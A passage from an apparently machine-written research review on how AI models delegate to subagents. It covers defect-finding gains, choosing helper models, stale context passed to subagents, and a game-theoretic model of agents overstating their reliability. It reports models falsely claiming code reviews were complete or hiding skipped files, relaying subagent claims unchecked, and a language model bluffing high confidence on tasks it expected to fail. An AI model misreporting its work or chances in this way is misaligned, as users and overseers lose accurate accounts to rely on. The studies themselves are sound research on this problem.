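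| All six | 67.0% → 87.3% | 49.9% → 69.6% | |

Every model found more defects with subagents, including the four that never chose to use them. Opus 5 gained 26 points. Working alone counts as underuse if a missed defect matters more than the cost of the extra tokens, as it probably does for a payments company about to release new software.

The gain seems to come from more reading. Each set of files fit into every model's context, so one agent could have read everything, but most didn't. When models chose freely, they reported a defect 83.2% of the time if they had read all the evidence for it and 1.8% of the time if they hadn't. Firmly telling a single agent to open every file might have brought some of the same benefit, but the experiment didn't test this.

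Having more copies of a model check the same work won't reliably catch errors that they all tend to miss. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single mathematical proof with a planted error, it often restated the faulty step in its correct form and approved the proof. A second copy could easily make the same mistake.

With subagents, the number of reviews with at least one unopened file fell from 342 to 195, out of 600 in each condition. But the main models misled the user in a larger share of these incomplete reviews, 93.8% compared with 80.7%, by claiming the review was complete or not mentioning the gap. The total number of misleading reviews still fell, from about 276 to 183, but the number in which the models admitted a gap fell proportionally more, from about 66 to 12.

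Most of that rise came from the Claude models, since the GPT models hid the gap more than 90% of the time in both conditions. One possible cause is that the main model doesn't check which files its subagents skipped. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's documentation for Opus 5, according to which the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". In the extended rule, this is a failure in *u*, and the user may never find out.

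### Choosing the helper

If the helper is a different model, the main model also has to judge what the helper is good at. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests this on 400 tasks, including web research, hard mathematics and tracing the cause of software failures. The main model chooses its helpers from six cheaper models, each with a short description based on public information. It can't use tools or answer by itself, so the test measures how it picks helpers and manages their work, but not how well it decides whether to delegate.

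Gao and colleagues then gave GPT-5.4, the best main model, three kinds of notes from earlier runs: general workflows, practical tips and profiles of how each helper had performed. Removing the profiles lowered its average score on four task types by 2.5 points, compared with 1.8 for the tips and 1.2 for the workflows. The public descriptions therefore seem to leave out things a main model needs to know about its helpers. However, the differences between these drops are small, given that scores from repeated runs of one setup had standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.6 points. The researchers also tested on the same benchmark that the notes came from.

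An automatic judge also rated how well the main models split up the work, assigned it and combined the results. The models scored lowest on combining the results, which again suggests that *u* is a weak spot.

At equal cost, Claude Haiku 4.5 did better with helpers than alone on three of the four task types. When writing long surveys, it scored 40.5 with helpers and 31.3 alone. But some of the helpers were other models, so the gain may come from their different abilities as well as from dividing the work.

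Ali and colleagues measured which models can delegate reliably. They work for Writer, which sells the harness and one of the models they tested. On tasks that required subagents, Writer's Palmyra X6 scored 0.86, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.85 and Gemini 3.1 scored 0.70. GLM 5.1 (0.58), Gemini Flash 3.5 (0.45) and Qwen 3.6 (0.42) did much worse. Ali and colleagues recommend switching delegation off for weaker models, which would prevent some overuse without the model having to judge anything.

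The scores only weakly support that advice. The test has 22 tasks across nine areas, so few can have involved delegation. The models also didn't attempt the delegation tasks without subagents, so Qwen 3.6 might have scored just as badly working alone. In that case, switching subagents off would save money but wouldn't improve its work.

### Passing on outdated conclusions

A main model can brief a subagent by writing a short message or by passing on its entire context. Passing on the entire context leaves nothing out, but it includes conclusions that the main model has since corrected. In *The Delegation Danger Band*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) tested how these outdated conclusions affect five small Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

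The tasks involved adding up or counting items and then choosing one of four answers. The subagent always had enough evidence to work out the answer. In one condition it received only the evidence. In the second it also received the main model's correct conclusion. The third added up to 32 copies of an earlier, wrong conclusion. The table gives accuracy, with the last two columns calculated from the published differences.

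| Model size | Evidence only | With correct conclusion | With correct conclusion and 32 wrong copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 53% | 82% | 53% |
| 1.7 billion | 66% | 97% | 47% |
| 4 billion | 82% | 100% | 97% |
| 8 billion | 85% | 100% | 98% |
| 14 billion | 80% | 100% | 100% |

The 1.7-billion-parameter model would have done better starting fresh than with the full context. The smallest model was also misled often, but it gained about as much from a correct conclusion as it lost from a wrong one. Adding neutral text of the same length did no harm, so the length of the context wasn't the problem.

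Thirty-two copies of one wrong note is an artificial amount. In a more realistic version, the main model wrote an early conclusion, received more data and wrote a correction. A single copy of the early conclusion significantly hurt the 1.7-billion-parameter model's performance, and 32 copies lowered it by 43 points compared with a fresh start. But half of the main models of that size never made the correction properly, and among those that did, the loss was 26 points.

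The larger models seem to have coped by comparing the two conclusions. When Hu and Ramachandran removed the correct conclusion and left only the wrong one, the 8-billion-parameter model followed it 94% of the time, even though the evidence contradicted it. Far stronger models now do most delegated work, and they may not fail in the same way. But a main model that hasn't noticed its own mistake will pass it on uncorrected, and every model tested did badly when given only the wrong conclusion.

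Hu and Ramachandran recommend passing on only selected material. Doing so worked better than sending the full context on all three sets of tasks, by 21 points on the synthetic ones and by 7 and 10 points on two sets of multi-hop questions. These figures are an upper limit, because the researchers knew which conclusion was right and a main model choosing what to include might not. Being given the correct conclusion also left the subagent with much less to work out than it would have with a normal brief.

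### Delegation and unaided competence

None of these five studies checks whether a model starts subagents on the tasks it would fail alone. Smyth and colleagues come closest, because they measured the same models on the same reviews with and without subagents, and also measured how often the models delegated by choice. Some models never delegated where it would have helped, but the results don't show whether Sonnet 5, which delegated in 61% of its runs, chose the right runs. None of the five uses reinforcement learning to train the decision to delegate either, so the evidence from calculators and search engines may not carry over to subagents.

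### When an agent gains by misreporting its reliability

A person deciding whether to hand a task to an agent often has to rely on what the agent says about its chances of success. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models what happens when the agent benefits from getting the work.

A user has a task worth *r* to her. She can do it herself, which takes effort *e* and always succeeds, or pay the agent a fee *f* that is less than *e*. The agent keeps the fee even if it fails. The payoffs for one task are as follows.

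| Outcome | User | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| User does the task herself | *r* − *e* | 0 |
| User delegates, agent succeeds | *r* − *f* | *f* |
| User delegates, agent fails | −*f* | *f* |

If the agent's chance of success is ρ, delegating is worth ρ*r* − *f* to the user on average. She should delegate only if

ρ > 1 − (*e* − *f*) / *r*

With a task worth $100, effort worth $40 and a fee of $10, the threshold is 0.70.

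The agent privately learns whether its chance of completing the task is high or low, say 0.9 or 0.3, and reports "high" or "low". Some agents always report honestly, while strategic ones report whatever earns them the most. Agents also differ in ability, meaning how often they have a high chance of completing a task. The user doesn't know an agent's honesty or ability at first, but she learns about both from its reports and results over two rounds. She sees a result only if she delegates the task.

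Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting by every agent can't be an equilibrium, a state in which nobody gains by changing strategy. If the user believed every report, she would treat a failure after "high" as bad luck, since even an agent with a 0.9 chance of success sometimes fails. An agent with a 0.3 chance could then report "high", collect the fee and keep its reputation for honesty.

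In the last round, strategic agents always report "high" if that can win them the fee. Suppose agents have a high chance of success on half of all tasks. In the example above, the user should then trust a "high" report only if more than half of the agents are honest. If only 30% are, a "high" report means a success rate of about 65%, which is below her threshold. She should then do every task herself, so the strategic agents' false reports lose the honest agents their work too.

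An agent that cares mostly about the current fee always exaggerates in the first round too. One that cares more about future work may instead report "low" when its chance of success is high. The user then does the task herself and never sees the agent fail. Agents underreport in this way only if the user believes that most agents are dishonest.

The researchers also put a language model in the agent's role and told it its true chance of success, so any false report came from the incentives rather than poor self-knowledge. The model reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. It also exaggerated on real tasks where it had to estimate its own accuracy, and its reports became less informative. It still bluffed less than the theory predicts for an agent that expects its bluffs to work, apparently because it underestimated how willing the user was to delegate.

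They calculated that these reports destroyed 68% of what the user and the agent could have gained from delegation. About 71% of that loss came from information the reports no longer contained, so even a user who understood exactly how the agent exaggerates couldn't recover it.

These results depend on the agent earning its fee whether it succeeds or fails. In the auction described earlier, a failure cost the agent $2, so an agent that overstated its chances would have won tasks that lost it money.
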